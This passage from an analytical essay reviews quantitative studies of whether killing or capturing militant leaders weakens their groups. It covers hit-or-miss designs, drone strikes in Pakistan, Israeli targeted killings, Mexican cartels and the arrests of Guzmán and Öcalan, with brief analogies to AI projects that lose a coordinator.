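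Langdon and colleagues found some support for Jordan's view among movements organized as armies. The two with more formal, hierarchical armies, the Irish Easter Rebellion and the Huk movement in the Philippines, became stronger after a leadership crisis, while three with looser armies failed. In their study, the two movements with a clear line of succession survived, but so did many without one. A succession plan probably helps, but these cases suggest a group can survive without it.

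**Communal support.** The raw counts fit Jordan's expectation that nationalist groups, which usually have an existing community behind them, withstand losses well. Among Price's nationalist groups, about 64 percent of those that lost a leader ended, compared with about 61 percent of those that did not.

In Tankel's roundtable, Megan Stewart, who studies how rebel movements govern, argues that Jordan's work really shows that insurgent movements that use terrorism are more resilient than terrorist organizations. If she is right, communal support would be only one of several advantages, since an insurgent movement may also govern people, collect taxes and train fighters. A dataset with many large insurgencies would then make decapitation look less effective than one consisting mostly of small urban cells.

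**Religion.** Jordan found that religious groups are especially resilient. In Langdon and colleagues' study, only one of the 11 cases involving a strongly religious movement ended in complete failure. Price found that religious groups generally last longer than nationalist ones but are more vulnerable to losing a leader. He attributes this vulnerability to the leader's role in interpreting the group's beliefs and goals.

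Price estimates that religious groups were 77 percent less likely to end than nationalist groups (a hazard ratio of 0.23), but then writes that they were almost five times as likely to end as nationalist groups after losing a leader. The raw counts make the second claim doubtful, since 17 of 36 religious groups ended after such a loss, compared with 23 of 36 nationalist groups. However, the counts ignore how long each group had existed, so they cannot show whether the claim is right.

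A more plausible reading is that losing a leader multiplies a religious group's risk of ending by almost five times as much as it multiplies a nationalist group's. Price used Cox models with interaction terms, which produce estimates of this kind. Multiplying the two figures (0.23 × 5) gives about 1.15, so religious and nationalist groups would be about equally likely to end after losing their leaders. Religious groups would start with a large advantage and lose most of it along with the leader, which is compatible with Jordan's view that they are durable and Price's view that their leaders are important.

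**Allies.** Price found that groups with allies were up to 52 percent less likely to end than groups without them. Allies can share money, information and skills. Groups with rivals were also less likely to end, by 39 percent, perhaps because rivals divide the government's attention or force a group to adapt. Jordan's review of Price's article mistakenly describes groups with allies as more likely to end than groups with rivals.

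The estimate for allies may have the same timing problem as the simple comparisons of groups that lost leaders. Price used a database that lists each group's allies in a general description. Long-lived groups have more time to make alliances, so if he treated an alliance as present throughout a group's life, the model would overestimate how much alliances help.

Alliances can also spread the effects of losing a leader. The political scientist Yasutaka Tominaga found that capturing a group's leader was associated with fewer operations by militant groups that the government had not targeted, especially the captured leader's allies. He found no such effect overall for killings. This complicates comparisons like Jordan's and Price's, which use groups that kept their leaders to estimate what would have happened without a loss. If a capture also weakens those groups, the comparison will understate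 its effect.

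## Comparing successful attempts on leaders with failed ones

Price could adjust only for differences between groups that he could measure. Another way to deal with selection is a hit-or-miss design, which compares successful attempts to remove a leader with failed ones. It assumes that once an attempt is under way, luck largely decides whether it succeeds. If so, hits and misses happen to similar groups at similar moments, and any difference in what follows comes from the loss of the leader.

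Johnston gives an example from Chechnya. Russian agents allegedly hid explosives in the car of a driver who was due to take the separatist leader Dzhokhar Dudayev to a conference. The driver used the car for weeks without noticing them. Dudayev survived because his itinerary changed shortly before the journey and he rode with someone else, which had nothing to do with how strong his movement was.

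*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) applied the design to assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. It found that successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to sustained moves toward democracy, and that assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. One person's death can therefore change an institution, at least where that person held most of the power. But states are very different from militant groups, so the study's method is more useful here than its result.

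The design would be hard to use on software projects. A coordinator who gets a job offer chooses whether to accept it, and is more likely to stay if the project is doing well. Comparing projects whose coordinators left with projects whose coordinators turned down offers would therefore reintroduce the selection problem.

### Johnston's 118 attempts

Johnston listed the top leaders of insurgent groups, searched English-language news reports for attempts to kill or capture them, and confirmed each attempt with a second source. The attempts he counted were shootings, planted bombs, raids and combat operations aimed at a leader's unit. He left out rumored plots and operations that began after the leader had escaped. In the 90 campaigns he studied, he found 118 attempts, 46 of which (39 percent) removed a leader.

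He then grouped the attempts by campaign and year. The main comparison covered 103 campaign-years, 45 in which the government removed a leader and 58 in which all its attempts failed.

He tested the assumption about luck by checking whether the two sets of campaign-years had looked alike the year before. They were similar in how democratic the government was, national income per person, the number of military personnel, the elevation of the war zone and its distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably (p = 0.07). His averages correspond to countries of about 68 million people for successful attempts and 32 million for failed ones. India probably accounts for much of this gap, since 11 of the 46 removals took place there.

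This check is weaker than it looks because all six variables describe the country or the terrain rather than the insurgents. The main worry is that governments catch leaders when the government side is already winning, because by then more people are informing on the group and its leader has fewer places to hide. Measures such as income and the height of mountains would not detect that. With only about 50 successful and 50 failed attempts, the test could also miss fairly large differences.

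### The effect on how wars end

Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in years when governments removed a leader than in years when attempts failed, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. Allowing for sampling error, the first figure could be from about 12 to 43 points and the second from about 18 to 46.

The effect on victory can be larger than the effect on whether a campaign ends, even though every victory ends a campaign, because campaigns can also end in other ways, such as a settlement or a government defeat. The two estimates imply that those other endings became about five percentage points less likely, a change well within the margin of error.

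Johnston doesn't list the victories, but the averages in his breakdown by length of campaign are enough to work them out:

| Length of campaign | Government victories in years with a removal | Government victories in years with only failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 10 of 33 | 1 of 42 |
| More than 10 years | 5 of 11 | 0 of 16 |
| **All** | **15 of 44** | **1 of 58** |

His separate breakdown by whether the insurgents wanted to take over the central government gives the same totals. The contrast is striking, but it is based on 16 victories, and his suggestion that removing a leader works better in long wars is based on five victories.

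The cases are also less independent than they appear. Seven of the 46 removals took place between 1986 and 1994 in Sikh separatist groups that were all fighting the Indian government. Five took place in one Algerian group, the GIA, which had already survived the loss of four leaders by the time its leader died in 2002. Johnston's margins of error account for links between attempts within a campaign, but not for links between campaigns.

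The timing is a bigger problem. Johnston records whether the government won in the same calendar year as the removal, and sometimes the victory causes the leader's death. His list includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, whom the army killed in 2009 as it captured the group's last territory. The Tigers would have lost the war even if he had escaped. A few such cases among the 15 victories would inflate the estimate considerably, although they would probably not account for all of it. For instance, if five of the victories were already certain, excluding those years would still leave governments winning in 10 of 39 years with a removal, or 26 percent, against 2 percent.

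### Raids, bombings and unreported failures

Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for shootings, 32 percent for combat operations and 29 percent for bombings. A raid usually requires troops who can reach the leader's hiding place, and a government that can send them may be closer to winning anyway. If so, success depends on the government's strength as well as on luck.

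Johnston therefore compared attempts that used the same method. The results changed very little, with the effect on victory going from 32 to 34 points, so differences between methods don't seem to explain his result. The high success rate of raids may partly reflect his rule for including attempts, since a raid that finds an empty camp may not count as an attempt.

Governments may also keep failures quiet. Johnston replies that insurgents have every reason to publicize them, and that missing failures would bias the estimate only if they were concentrated in years when campaigns were ending. He thinks this unlikely because reporters pay most attention to a war at critical moments. News of a victory could equally crowd out news of an earlier failed raid. But even if reporters missed five failed attempts in years when the government won, governments would have won in 6 of 63 years with failed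 attempts, and the gap would still be about 25 points.

### The effect on violence

The results on violence are much less stable. The table below converts Johnston's estimates into percentage differences between years with a removal and years with only failed attempts. All the estimates adjust for the decade and the number of attempts that year.

| Further adjustments | Deaths | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
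| None | 54% fewer (not significant) | 24% more (not significant) |
| Region and method | 86% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Region, method and the previous year's level | 81% fewer | 81% fewer |

Johnston describes the first estimate for attacks as negative, but the number in his table is positive, so one of them is wrong. With either sign, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. He concludes from the adjusted estimates that removing leaders reduces violence.

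If luck decided which attempts succeeded, adjusting for region and method should make the estimates more precise without changing them much. The estimated effect on victory does stay between 31 and 34 points. But the same adjustments change the estimated effect on attacks from a possible increase to a decrease by half. Chance differences between successful and failed attempts could cause this in a sample of 102, but the results on violence still depend on modeling choices, unlike the results on victory.

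### When a miss has effects of its own

A difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts does not show which of them caused it. Suppose a government has a 20 percent chance of winning each year if it leaves the leader alone. If a successful attempt raises this to 40 percent and a failed one has no effect, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap is the same if a successful attempt has no effect and a failed one cuts the chance to zero by killing bystanders and angering the population.

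To separate the effects of successful and failed attempts, Johnston added years without any attempt to the comparison. He estimated how likely an attempt was in each campaign-year, sorted the years into four bands with similar likelihoods, and compared years within each band. Removing a leader raised the chance that the campaign ended by 28 percentage points and the chance of victory by 29. Failed attempts lowered both by one to three points, a difference that could easily be random. He concluded that the successful attempts account for his result and that there is little evidence of blowback.

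He acknowledges that this test is more speculative, because governments do not choose at random when to strike. The test also could not have detected much blowback. Governments won in only about 5 percent of all campaign-years, so a failed attempt could lower their chance of winning by five percentage points at most.

In her review, Jordan adds that blowback can take forms Johnston did not measure. A failed attack may kill civilians and give their relatives a motive for revenge, or teach the group to protect itself better. She also argues that judging decapitation as a strategy requires a comparison with groups that never lost a leader, and that some groups in the failed-attempt category may have lost leaders earlier. The GIA shows that such earlier losses are a real possibility. But a comparison with groups nobody attacked would reintroduce the bias that Johnston's design is meant to avoid.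 Johnston estimates what a success adds once a government has decided to strike, while Jordan wants to know whether it should adopt the strategy at all.

Jordan also objects that Johnston's data stop in 2003 and miss many later removals that did not destroy the group. This is only partly right, because five of the 46 removals date from 2004 to 2009. She also objects that he studied insurgencies, which need not target civilians. This matters more when comparing his results with those on terrorist groups. Finally, she notes that he offers no theory of when removal works. Johnston found no significant difference between communist, separatist and Islamist insurgencies and others, although only ten of the removals involved Islamist groups.

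### Drone strikes in Pakistan

More than sixty studies have examined targeted killing, according to the Modern War Institute's *Do Targeted Strikes Work?*, but only a handful compare successful attempts with failed ones. Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, made this comparison for American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015, and her results point in the opposite direction from Johnston's.

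She started with 443 accounts of strikes collected by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organization. In 137 of them the target was a named "leader", but press reports tend to overstate the rank of people killed by drones. She therefore kept only the 45 strikes on people whom a Stanford University project on militant groups independently listed as leaders. Of these, 15 killed their target and 30 missed.

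For each of 13 groups, she counted attacks by month and compared the change after a successful attempt with the change after a failed one. This improves on Johnston's comparison because each group serves partly as its own baseline. She also adjusted for anything that affected all the groups in a given month. Successful attempts and attacks both became more common over time, and without this adjustment those trends could look like an effect of killing leaders.

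Groups attacked more after hits than after misses. Over the following six months, the increase was statistically significant in the second month (48 percent), the third (70 percent) and the sixth (53 percent). Groups averaged about seven attacks a month after a miss. An earlier version of Rigterink's paper put the increase at 29 attacks per group over six months. She found no significant effect beyond the seventh month. Misses had no detectable effect, so blowback from failed strikes does not seem to explain the difference.

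The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 15 hits. The 48 percent increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 115 percent. The effect was weaker when she used the looser definition of a leader, with all 137 strikes.

The result also depends on what counts as al-Qaeda. Six of the 15 hits were on al-Qaeda leaders, and Rigterink counted attacks by the group's branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere as al-Qaeda attacks. These branches carried out about 98 percent of the attacks she attributed to al-Qaeda. When she left them out, the effect disappeared for the sample as a whole. She includes them because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to control them, but accepts that readers who disagree may have to conclude that the strikes had no effect on the number of attacks. This reliance on the branches is a serious weakness, since attacks in Iraq and Yemen also rose and fell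 for local reasons.

### Did the groups lose control of their members?

Rigterink favors the principal-agent theory that a new leader cannot restrain members who want more violence. After successful attempts, attacks on private targets increased, and so did unclaimed attacks. Leaders may have disowned the unclaimed attacks because they had not approved them. The effect was larger for al-Qaeda and the Afghan Taliban, the two groups she classed as centrally controlled. She also found signs of infighting and splintering, although both were rare.

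The increase she reports in attacks on civilian targets largely repeats the main result, because that category covers almost every attack in her data. Claimed attacks and attacks on military targets also increased, but she acknowledges that these increases fit a different explanation, in which a group wants to show that it is still strong or to take revenge.

Only two of the 15 hits killed someone who had ever been first in command of a group. In most of the other cases the head of the group was presumably still in place, so a struggling new leader at the top cannot explain the increase. A regional or factional commander's death might still loosen control over that commander's followers.

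Another possible explanation is that military pressure on the groups eased after hits. In the six months after a hit, Pakistani forces conducted operations against 13 percent of the groups, compared with 37 percent after a miss, and drone strikes were also less frequent. Neither difference is quite statistically significant. Rigterink adjusted for drone strikes throughout, and her result held when she adjusted for Pakistani operations in the years for which she had data, so reduced pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

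### Why the two studies disagree

Johnston's firmest result is about whether wars end, which Rigterink did not study. Both could be right if removing a leader ends some groups and provokes the rest to attack more. Suppose a third of groups stop fighting after losing a leader, roughly the share of government victories in Johnston's data, while the others attack 50% more often. The average number of attacks would then stay the same.

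The results for attacks do conflict. Johnston's adjusted estimates show large falls and Rigterink's show increases. This may be partly because Johnston counted attacks by calendar year. If a government kills a leader in November, that year's count includes ten months of attacks from when the leader was alive. Rigterink's monthly data avoid this problem and can detect a surge that lasts half a year. Neither study settles whether attacks rise or fall, because his estimates change so much with the adjustments and hers depend so much on al-Qaeda's branches.

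The two studies also cover different leaders and settings. Johnston studied top leaders of insurgencies, many of which were fighting a government whose troops could follow up on a leader's removal. Rigterink studied mostly lower-ranking leaders of groups that sheltered in a region with little government oversight and were attacked from the air. Johnston thinks removing a leader helps mainly as part of a wider campaign. If he is right, much of the damage comes from an opponent who exploits the confusion before a successor can take over. A decentralized AI project that lost a coordinator to illness or another employer would face no such opponent and would usually have time to find a replacement.

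## Following one campaign over time: Israel, Pakistan and Mexico

Johnston compared wars that differed in many ways, including terrain and the insurgents' aims. Following one conflict week by week avoids many of these differences, because the same opponents are fighting over the same territory throughout. Weekly counts of attacks, a type of time series, can also show how quickly an effect appears and how long it lasts. If attacks stop for a week after a leader's death and then resume, Price's data would record only that the group survived.

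The main weakness of this approach is that governments rarely change one thing at a time. If an army kills several bomb makers in the spring while also building a fence and posting guards outside cafés, the dates alone can't show why fewer bombs go off that summer. Weekly data help with sudden effects, since a fence goes up gradually and can't explain a sharp drop in the week after a killing. They help much less if the killings weaken a group over two years, because that decline will look much like the effect of the fence.

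### Targeted killings in the second intifada

The second intifada, a Palestinian uprising against Israel, began in September 2000. Israel killed militants of all ranks during the uprising, so the evidence covers more than the loss of top leaders.

Hafez and Hatfield (2006), in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*, counted Palestinian attacks over the 191 weeks ending in June 2004. Israel carried out about 151 assassinations in that period. The count included attacks that Israeli forces foiled, because these were still attempts. In almost every model, assassinations did not predict the number of attacks in the same week or up to four weeks later. Hafez and Hatfield concluded that assassinations neither reduced nor increased attacks.

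One of the exceptions looks large. In one model, attacks rose by about 0.7 three weeks after each assassination, compared with only two or three attacks in an ordinary week. Hafez and Hatfield set this aside because assassinations explained just 0.5 percent of the variation in attacks. But attacks vary for many other reasons, so an effect can be sizeable and still explain little of the variation. A better reason for doubt is that a simpler model of the same interval gave an increase of 0.16, which was not statistically significant. They also ran dozens of tests, and a few would look significant by chance.

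Hafez and Hatfield found no sign that assassinations worked better when combined with military incursions into Palestinian towns. Weeks with more incursions had more attacks, probably because Israel sent in troops when attacks increased. The share of attacks that succeeded fell over the whole period. Hafez and Hatfield suggest that checkpoints, guards, better intelligence and the barrier that Israel began building in June 2002 may explain this, but they did not test these measures.

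Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, counted deaths as well as attacks. Their main model covers 189 weeks up to April 2004 and has roughly this form:

Israeli deaths this week = a + b₁ × (killings last week) + b₂ × (killings two weeks ago) + other factors

Here b₁ and b₂ are the changes in Israeli deaths that follow each successful targeted killing. The other factors include failed attempts, recent deaths on both sides, the phase of the conflict and the length of the barrier.

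Recent deaths matter because Israel did not time its targeted killings at random. In the week after a suicide attack that killed Israelis, Palestinian deaths rose by about 6.7, including about one in targeted killings. Attacks that killed nobody had no such effect. Targeted killings therefore tended to follow unusually deadly weeks, after which Israeli deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

After these adjustments, each successful killing reduced Israeli deaths by about 1.1 in the following week. That is a large change, since Israeli deaths averaged about 4.4 a week over the uprising as a whole. But when Jaeger and Paserman counted killings over longer periods, the effect disappeared:

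| Period in which the killing took place | Change in Israeli deaths per week | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Previous week | −1.12 | −2.00 to −0.24 |
| Previous 2 weeks | −0.27 | −1.06 to +0.53 |
| Previous 4 weeks | 0.00 | −0.49 to +0.49 |
| Previous 8 weeks | +0.04 | −0.48 to +0.56 |
| Previous 12 weeks | −0.29 | −0.73 to +0.15 |

They conclude that Palestinian groups quickly reorganized and returned to their usual level of activity. The one-week estimate supports a brief disruption, but the estimates for longer periods are too imprecise to rule out further effects. A reduction of 0.29 deaths a week for twelve weeks would total about 3.5 fewer deaths for each killing, with a range from about nine fewer to two more.

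It is also unclear whether the target's death caused the drop. Failed attempts had no statistically significant effect, but more than 80 percent of attempts succeeded, so there were few failures to study. Over the first two weeks, the estimates add up to about 1.6 fewer deaths after a failed attempt and 0.5 fewer after a successful one. Both totals are very uncertain, and they provide no evidence that successful attempts reduced deaths more than failed ones.

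### Disruption or vigilance?

Israel may have raised its guard after each killing because it expected revenge, which would reduce deaths even if the militants were as capable as before. To test this, Jaeger and Paserman divided the Palestinian territories into 16 districts and recorded where each attacker came from. In the week after a killing, deaths caused by attackers from the same district fell by 0.185, compared with 0.058 for attackers from each of the other districts. They took this as strong evidence that killings incapacitated local militants, but accepted that vigilance may have played some part.

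But there are fifteen other districts, and a reduction of 0.058 deaths in each adds up to about 0.87, so more than four-fifths of the first week's drop came from outside the district where the killing occurred. This fits greater Israeli vigilance at least as well as local disruption. Killing a militant who organized attacks across several districts could also produce this pattern, so the test doesn't show which explanation is right. The effect in the victim's own district does last into the second week, which is better evidence of disruption there.

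The results differ when all attempted suicide attacks are counted, including those that killed no one. In the weekly data, killings had no clear effect on the number of attacks. By Jaeger and Paserman's formula for the monthly data, a month with one killing led to about one more attack the next month than a month with none, and a month with three killings led to about two more. The increase disappeared at around six killings. They suggest that the desire for revenge has the stronger effect at first, and that disruption outweighs it when Israel kills more people.

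Little evidence supports the second half of that explanation, because only four months had five or more killings. An Israeli military count that included prevented attacks produced a similar curve, but that count partly depends on how much the army knew. The count rose sharply after Israel's major offensive in the West Bank in 2002, when intelligence probably improved.

The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The killings had little effect on the number of attacks from week to week, but Israeli deaths fell briefly, perhaps because the attacks were less effective or Israel was better prepared. Neither study supports the belief that each killing set off a wave of deadly revenge.

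### Hamas since 2002

Israel killed several senior Hamas figures during the uprising. In July 2002, an Israeli aircraft bombed the apartment building of Salah Shehada, who had directed up to 52 operations that killed 220 civilians and 16 soldiers, according to *Do Targeted Killings Work?* (Byman, 2006). Israel killed Yassin in March 2004 and then his successor, Rantisi. In a newspaper poll on the night after Yassin's death, 81 percent of Israelis expected the killing to lead to more terrorism, though 60 percent supported the decision.

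The expected surge did not last, if it came at all. Suicide bombings by all Palestinian groups killed 215 Israelis in 2002, 137 in 2003 and 54 between the start of 2004 and mid-January 2005. They killed 23 in the rest of 2005, 13 in 2006 and three in 2007. This decline started before Yassin and Rantisi died, so it can't simply be credited to their deaths. By the time they died, Israel had also carried out its West Bank offensive and begun the barrier.

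Kirchofer's *Targeted Killings and Compellence* proposes a slower mechanism. A group may hold back from attacks if it fears that a long campaign of killings will leave it without leaders and so endanger its cause. Weekly comparisons would largely miss this effect, because the threat remains in weeks when nobody dies. The slowness also makes the theory difficult to test, because the barrier and the raids continued through the same months.

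Hamas outlasted Yassin and Rantisi and later took control of Gaza. It attacked Israel in October 2023, and in the war that followed Israel killed most of its senior leaders, including Ismail Haniyeh, the head of its political bureau, in July 2024 and his successor, Yahya Sinwar, that October. A year later, Hamas still had enough leadership to negotiate a ceasefire and release the remaining living hostages.

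It is hard to tell how much its leaders' deaths weakened Hamas, because Israeli forces also killed thousands of its fighters, destroyed tunnels and weapons, and occupied much of Gaza. That would have weakened any group, even with all its leaders alive. Hamas's survival is therefore better evidence about how groups replace leaders than its losses are about the effect of killing them.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

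Militant violence in Pakistan's tribal areas began rising in mid-2007, while American drone strikes remained rare until the autumn of 2008. The United States may have been responding to violence that was already increasing, so a graph of the two rising together would not show that strikes caused violence.

In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi compared weeks within each of the region's seven districts, known as agencies, from January 2007 to September 2011. They adjusted for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected the whole region in a given week, such as a religious festival that reduced attacks.

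Attacks averaged 0.88 a week in each agency overall, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. The number of people killed or injured fell from an average of 2.77 to an estimated 1.73. Johnston and Sarbahi describe these as declines of about five and 25 percentage points, but their averages imply declines of about 23 and 38 percent. They also found slightly less violence in nearby areas, which suggests that militants were not simply moving their attacks elsewhere.

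They found no basis for concluding that any of these effects lasted beyond the week of the strike. Even the count for that week combines attacks from before and after the strike.

Johnston and Sarbahi argue that the exact week of a strike was largely a matter of chance. Clouds could hide a target, the drones could be needed in another country, or an official who had to approve the strike could be away. But the weather may also have affected the militants. Osama bin Laden advised his followers not to leave their safe houses on clear days. If they listened, clear skies would have allowed more strikes and discouraged militant attacks, even if the strikes achieved nothing. Adjusting for the week accounts for weather shared by the whole region, but not for differences in weather between agencies.

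Mahmood and Jetter (2019) studied 420 drone strikes between 2006 and 2016, using wind as an instrument to isolate their effect. Wind affects whether drones can operate. If it has no other connection with terrorism, differences in terrorism between calm and windy periods should come from the strikes. The results suggest that strikes encouraged terrorism, but it is hard to verify that wind has no separate influence on militants, because they also watch the weather.

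These results may conflict less than they seem to, because strikes could suppress attacks for a few days and provoke more later. Rigterink estimates that attacks increased in some of the months after a leader's death, which would fit that sequence. Johnston and Sarbahi's study covers too short a period after each strike to rule it out.

### Is it the leader's death that matters?

Johnston and Sarbahi's averages imply about 265 strikes but only about 40 deaths of senior leaders, so killing leaders cannot be the main reason violence was lower in weeks with strikes. After adjusting for the number of strikes, they found that a leader's death was associated with a further fall in attacks but had no statistically significant effect on the number of casualties. They caution that the American government has never published its criteria for calling someone a senior leader, and the people in this category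 seem to have varied a good deal.

*Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* attributes a drop in violence to an American drone program but concludes that the damage from the strikes was too small to account for all of it. Much of the drop came from militants' efforts to avoid becoming targets. They moved around less, had trouble communicating and trusted one another less. A commander who survived might be unable to organize an attack because he dared not use a phone or meet his men.

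If this is right, a group could recover once the drones left, even if its leaders were dead, or remain paralyzed under surveillance with all its leaders alive. Studies that count only successful killings would then attribute some of the effect of surveillance to leaders' deaths.

### Al-Qaeda after four killings

Hepworth (2014), in *Terrorist retaliation?*, tested whether al-Qaeda and related groups took revenge for the deaths of four prominent figures. Zarqawi and his successor Abu Ayub al-Masri, who died in 2010, had led al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. Bin Laden and the Yemen-based preacher Anwar al-Awlaki were both killed in 2011. Only bin Laden died in Pakistan, so the study covers a movement spread over several countries.

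Hepworth counted attacks in the two months before and after each killing. The totals were almost identical:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by all the groups | 152 | 153 |
| Average deaths per attack | 4.16 | 3.01 |
| Attacks by the dead leader's own group | 14 | 18 |
| Average deaths per attack by that group | 9.43 | 7.89 |

He found no evidence of retaliation. However, about 90 percent of the attacks came from groups that had not lost a leader, so the matching totals mostly reflect how allies behaved. The groups that had lost a leader attacked slightly more often but killed fewer people each time. Multiplying the number of attacks by the deaths per attack gives about 132 deaths before and 142 after, hardly a change.

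The counts also come from the Global Terrorism Database, which seems to have missed most of the attacks by Zarqawi's group in 2006, so a count of 14 or 18 could easily hide a large increase or decrease.

Hepworth gives two reasons why retaliation might not appear even if members were furious. The death may have made them want to attack more but left them less able to, or they may already have been attacking as much as their resources allowed. Attack counts can't show which explanation is right, but the leader's death damaged the group under the first and may have had no effect under the second.

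### Mexico and the market for successors

Mexico's government began a military campaign against drug cartels in December 2006 and captured or killed many of their leaders. Homicides rose steeply over the next few years. As in Israel, the trend alone is not enough to isolate the effect of removing leaders, because the government was also sending soldiers into contested areas and the cartels were fighting one another for territory.

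Price's point about profits and successors helps explain how homicides can rise while the drug trade continues. Suppose a trafficker controls a route that earns a million dollars a month. After his arrest, the suppliers, buyers and road remain, and the money goes to whoever can restart the shipments. A deputy can use it to pay the same drivers and guards. If he fails, a rival cartel has a strong incentive to take over the route.

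The same profits can make succession violent, because several people may want the route and none can ask a court to decide who owns it. More people might then die while the quantity of drugs stays the same, and the original cartel might disappear.

Someone who takes over a small political group inherits the danger but not the kind of income that trafficking brings. But an insurgent movement that taxes a territory can also pay its people, and a trafficker's suppliers may refuse to deal with a successor they don't know.

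Some AI projects can also reward a successor. A company that earns money from an open model has a reason to hire a replacement for a coordinator who leaves, or to continue the work under its own name.

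## Capturing leaders: Guzmán, Öcalan and the comparison with killing

Price, Johnston and Jordan all combine killings and arrests in their main results. But a captured leader can still talk to the police and sometimes to his followers, so arrests may have quite different effects from killings.

Price sets out arguments for both capturing and killing leaders. Arrest raises fewer legal and moral objections, and the police can question a prisoner about people, money and plans. Seeing their leader in custody may demoralize a group's members. In *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), Audrey Kurth Cronin suggests that arrest tends to work better than assassination because prison takes away a leader's mystique and shows the power of the courts. A captured leader may also negotiate, or tell his followers to stop fighting.

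Supporters of killing leaders think it deters people from replacing them and forces a group to spend resources protecting whoever does. It also leaves followers with no captured leader to free. In 1977, the Red Army Faction kidnapped the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer and demanded that West Germany release Andreas Baader and other prisoners. The government refused, and the kidnappers murdered Schleyer.

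Some of these arguments don't really distinguish capture from killing. A life sentence might also deter successors, and a group that expects more arrests also has to protect its new leader. Troops who raid a hideout can seize its records whether or not the leader survives, so the value of those records favors raids over missiles more than it favors capture over killing.

### Price's three models

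Price divided the removals in his data into killings, captures, and captures after which the leader died in the state's hands. The last category includes executions and deaths from injuries, often during brutal interrogations. In theory, it gives a government both the information from a capture and the deterrent effect of a killing. He compared the methods in three models, numbered 11 to 13 in his article:

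| Model | What it measures | Increase in group mortality, from largest to smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Only the first time a group lost a leader to the state | Captured then killed, captured, killed |
| 12 | An effect that lasts until the group loses another leader | Captured, killed, captured then killed |
| 13 | An effect that lasts two years | Captured then killed had the largest; Price does not rank the others |

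Every method raised group mortality in every model, although in model 13 the result for leaders captured and then killed was significant only at the 10 percent level. The ranking of the methods changed from one model to the next, and the differences between them were never statistically significant, so Price could not say which method ends groups faster. With only 131 groups split among three methods, even a fairly large difference might not have shown up.

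In Price's model 11, groups were more likely to end after their leader was killed than if they had kept the leader, but the estimated increase was larger after a capture. Price also writes that any deterrent effect of killing should appear in this model, and that it did, but these estimates don't support the idea that killing has an extra deterrent effect.

Selection bias is a problem here too. Ulaş Erdoğdu (2025), in *Leadership decapitation in civil war*, points out that an arrest usually requires better intelligence than a killing and puts the government's forces in more danger, especially now that drones can kill from a distance. Governments that arrest leaders may therefore be stronger or better informed than those that kill them, which would make capture look more effective than it is.

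Group mortality also misses much of what a captured leader might do, because a group counts as surviving whether its leader orders a ceasefire or more attacks. The two best-known captures, of Abimael Guzmán in Peru and Abdullah Öcalan in Turkey, show how much this difference can matter.

### Shining Path after Guzmán

Guzmán, a former philosophy professor, led Shining Path into war against the Peruvian state in 1980. His followers called him President Gonzalo and treated his ideas as the next stage of Marxism after Mao. Members wrote letters pledging obedience to him personally. He had not prepared a successor, but this devotion would have made him very hard to replace even if he had.

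Police arrested Guzmán at a house in Lima on September 12, 1992, along with several other senior members of Shining Path, and seized party records. The government then put him in a cage, dressed in a striped prison uniform, and showed him to journalists. A military court sentenced him to life in prison. In 1993 he wrote to the government from prison to ask for peace talks.

The request split the party. Many imprisoned members accepted it, but a faction led by Óscar Ramírez Durand rejected it and kept fighting. Violence fell steeply over the next few years, and the authorities captured Ramírez Durand in 1999. A small remnant survives in a coca-growing valley region in south-central Peru, where it makes money from the cocaine trade. It has disowned Guzmán, who died in prison in 2021.

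Johnston includes Guzmán's 1992 arrest among cases in which removing a leader was vital to defeating a group. Jordan disagrees and attributes Shining Path's demise mainly to weaknesses that developed after the arrest. In her account, summarized in Stanford University Press' *Table of Contents for Leadership Decapitation*, the group withstood the arrest because it still had an organized bureaucracy and a great deal of popular support. It later lost much of both, which made it more vulnerable to further attacks on its leaders.

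However, Guzmán's arrest may have helped cause these weaknesses. The seized records could help the police find the people who ran the party, and his request for talks set its members against one another. If a group loses its bureaucracy because its leader is in prison, that loss is part of how the arrest worked, not a rival explanation. Jordan's claim that the group did not simply fall apart after Guzmán's arrest is better supported, since part of it fought on for years.

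There were also other causes. Shining Path had turned many villagers against it by killing local leaders and interfering with markets. Peasants formed militias, known as *rondas campesinas*, which the army later armed. By September 1992 these militias had already driven the group out of much of the Andean countryside.

In May 1992, four months before the arrest, the government had also changed the law to offer lighter sentences to members who surrendered or informed on others. New courts with anonymous judges convicted suspects quickly, including many innocent people. The effects of these changes are difficult to separate from the effect of the arrest because they came at almost the same time and probably reinforced it. A member considering surrender had more reason to do so after seeing Guzmán in a cage.

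The militias explain Shining Path's losses in the countryside better than its decline in Lima, where it was still setting off large car bombs in July 1992. Most plausibly, the group was already losing rural support and the arrest greatly sped up its decline. It is less clear how much of the arrest's effect depended on Guzmán being alive. If the police had shot him during the raid, they would still have had the records, but he could not have asked his followers to make peace.

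### Öcalan's arrest and the 1999 ceasefire

Öcalan founded the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which began an insurgency in Turkey in 1984. He directed it from Syria until the Syrian government forced him out in 1998. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya on February 15, 1999. By then, the conflict had killed nearly 30,000 people.

At first, the PKK increased its attacks, retaliating for the capture with a large campaign against Turkish security forces and civilians. Öcalan opposed the campaign because he thought it would make peace less likely. In May, the council that had taken over the organization declared its loyalty to him. At his trial, he said he was ready to serve the Turkish state and expressed sorrow for the families of the soldiers his group had killed. The court sentenced him to death at the end of June, but the government never carried out the sentence.

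On August 2, Öcalan called for a ceasefire and told the PKK to withdraw its fighters from Turkey. The council announced the withdrawal on August 25. He also ordered several senior members to give themselves up as a gesture of goodwill. Within two weeks, 15 had returned to Turkey, where the authorities arrested all of them.

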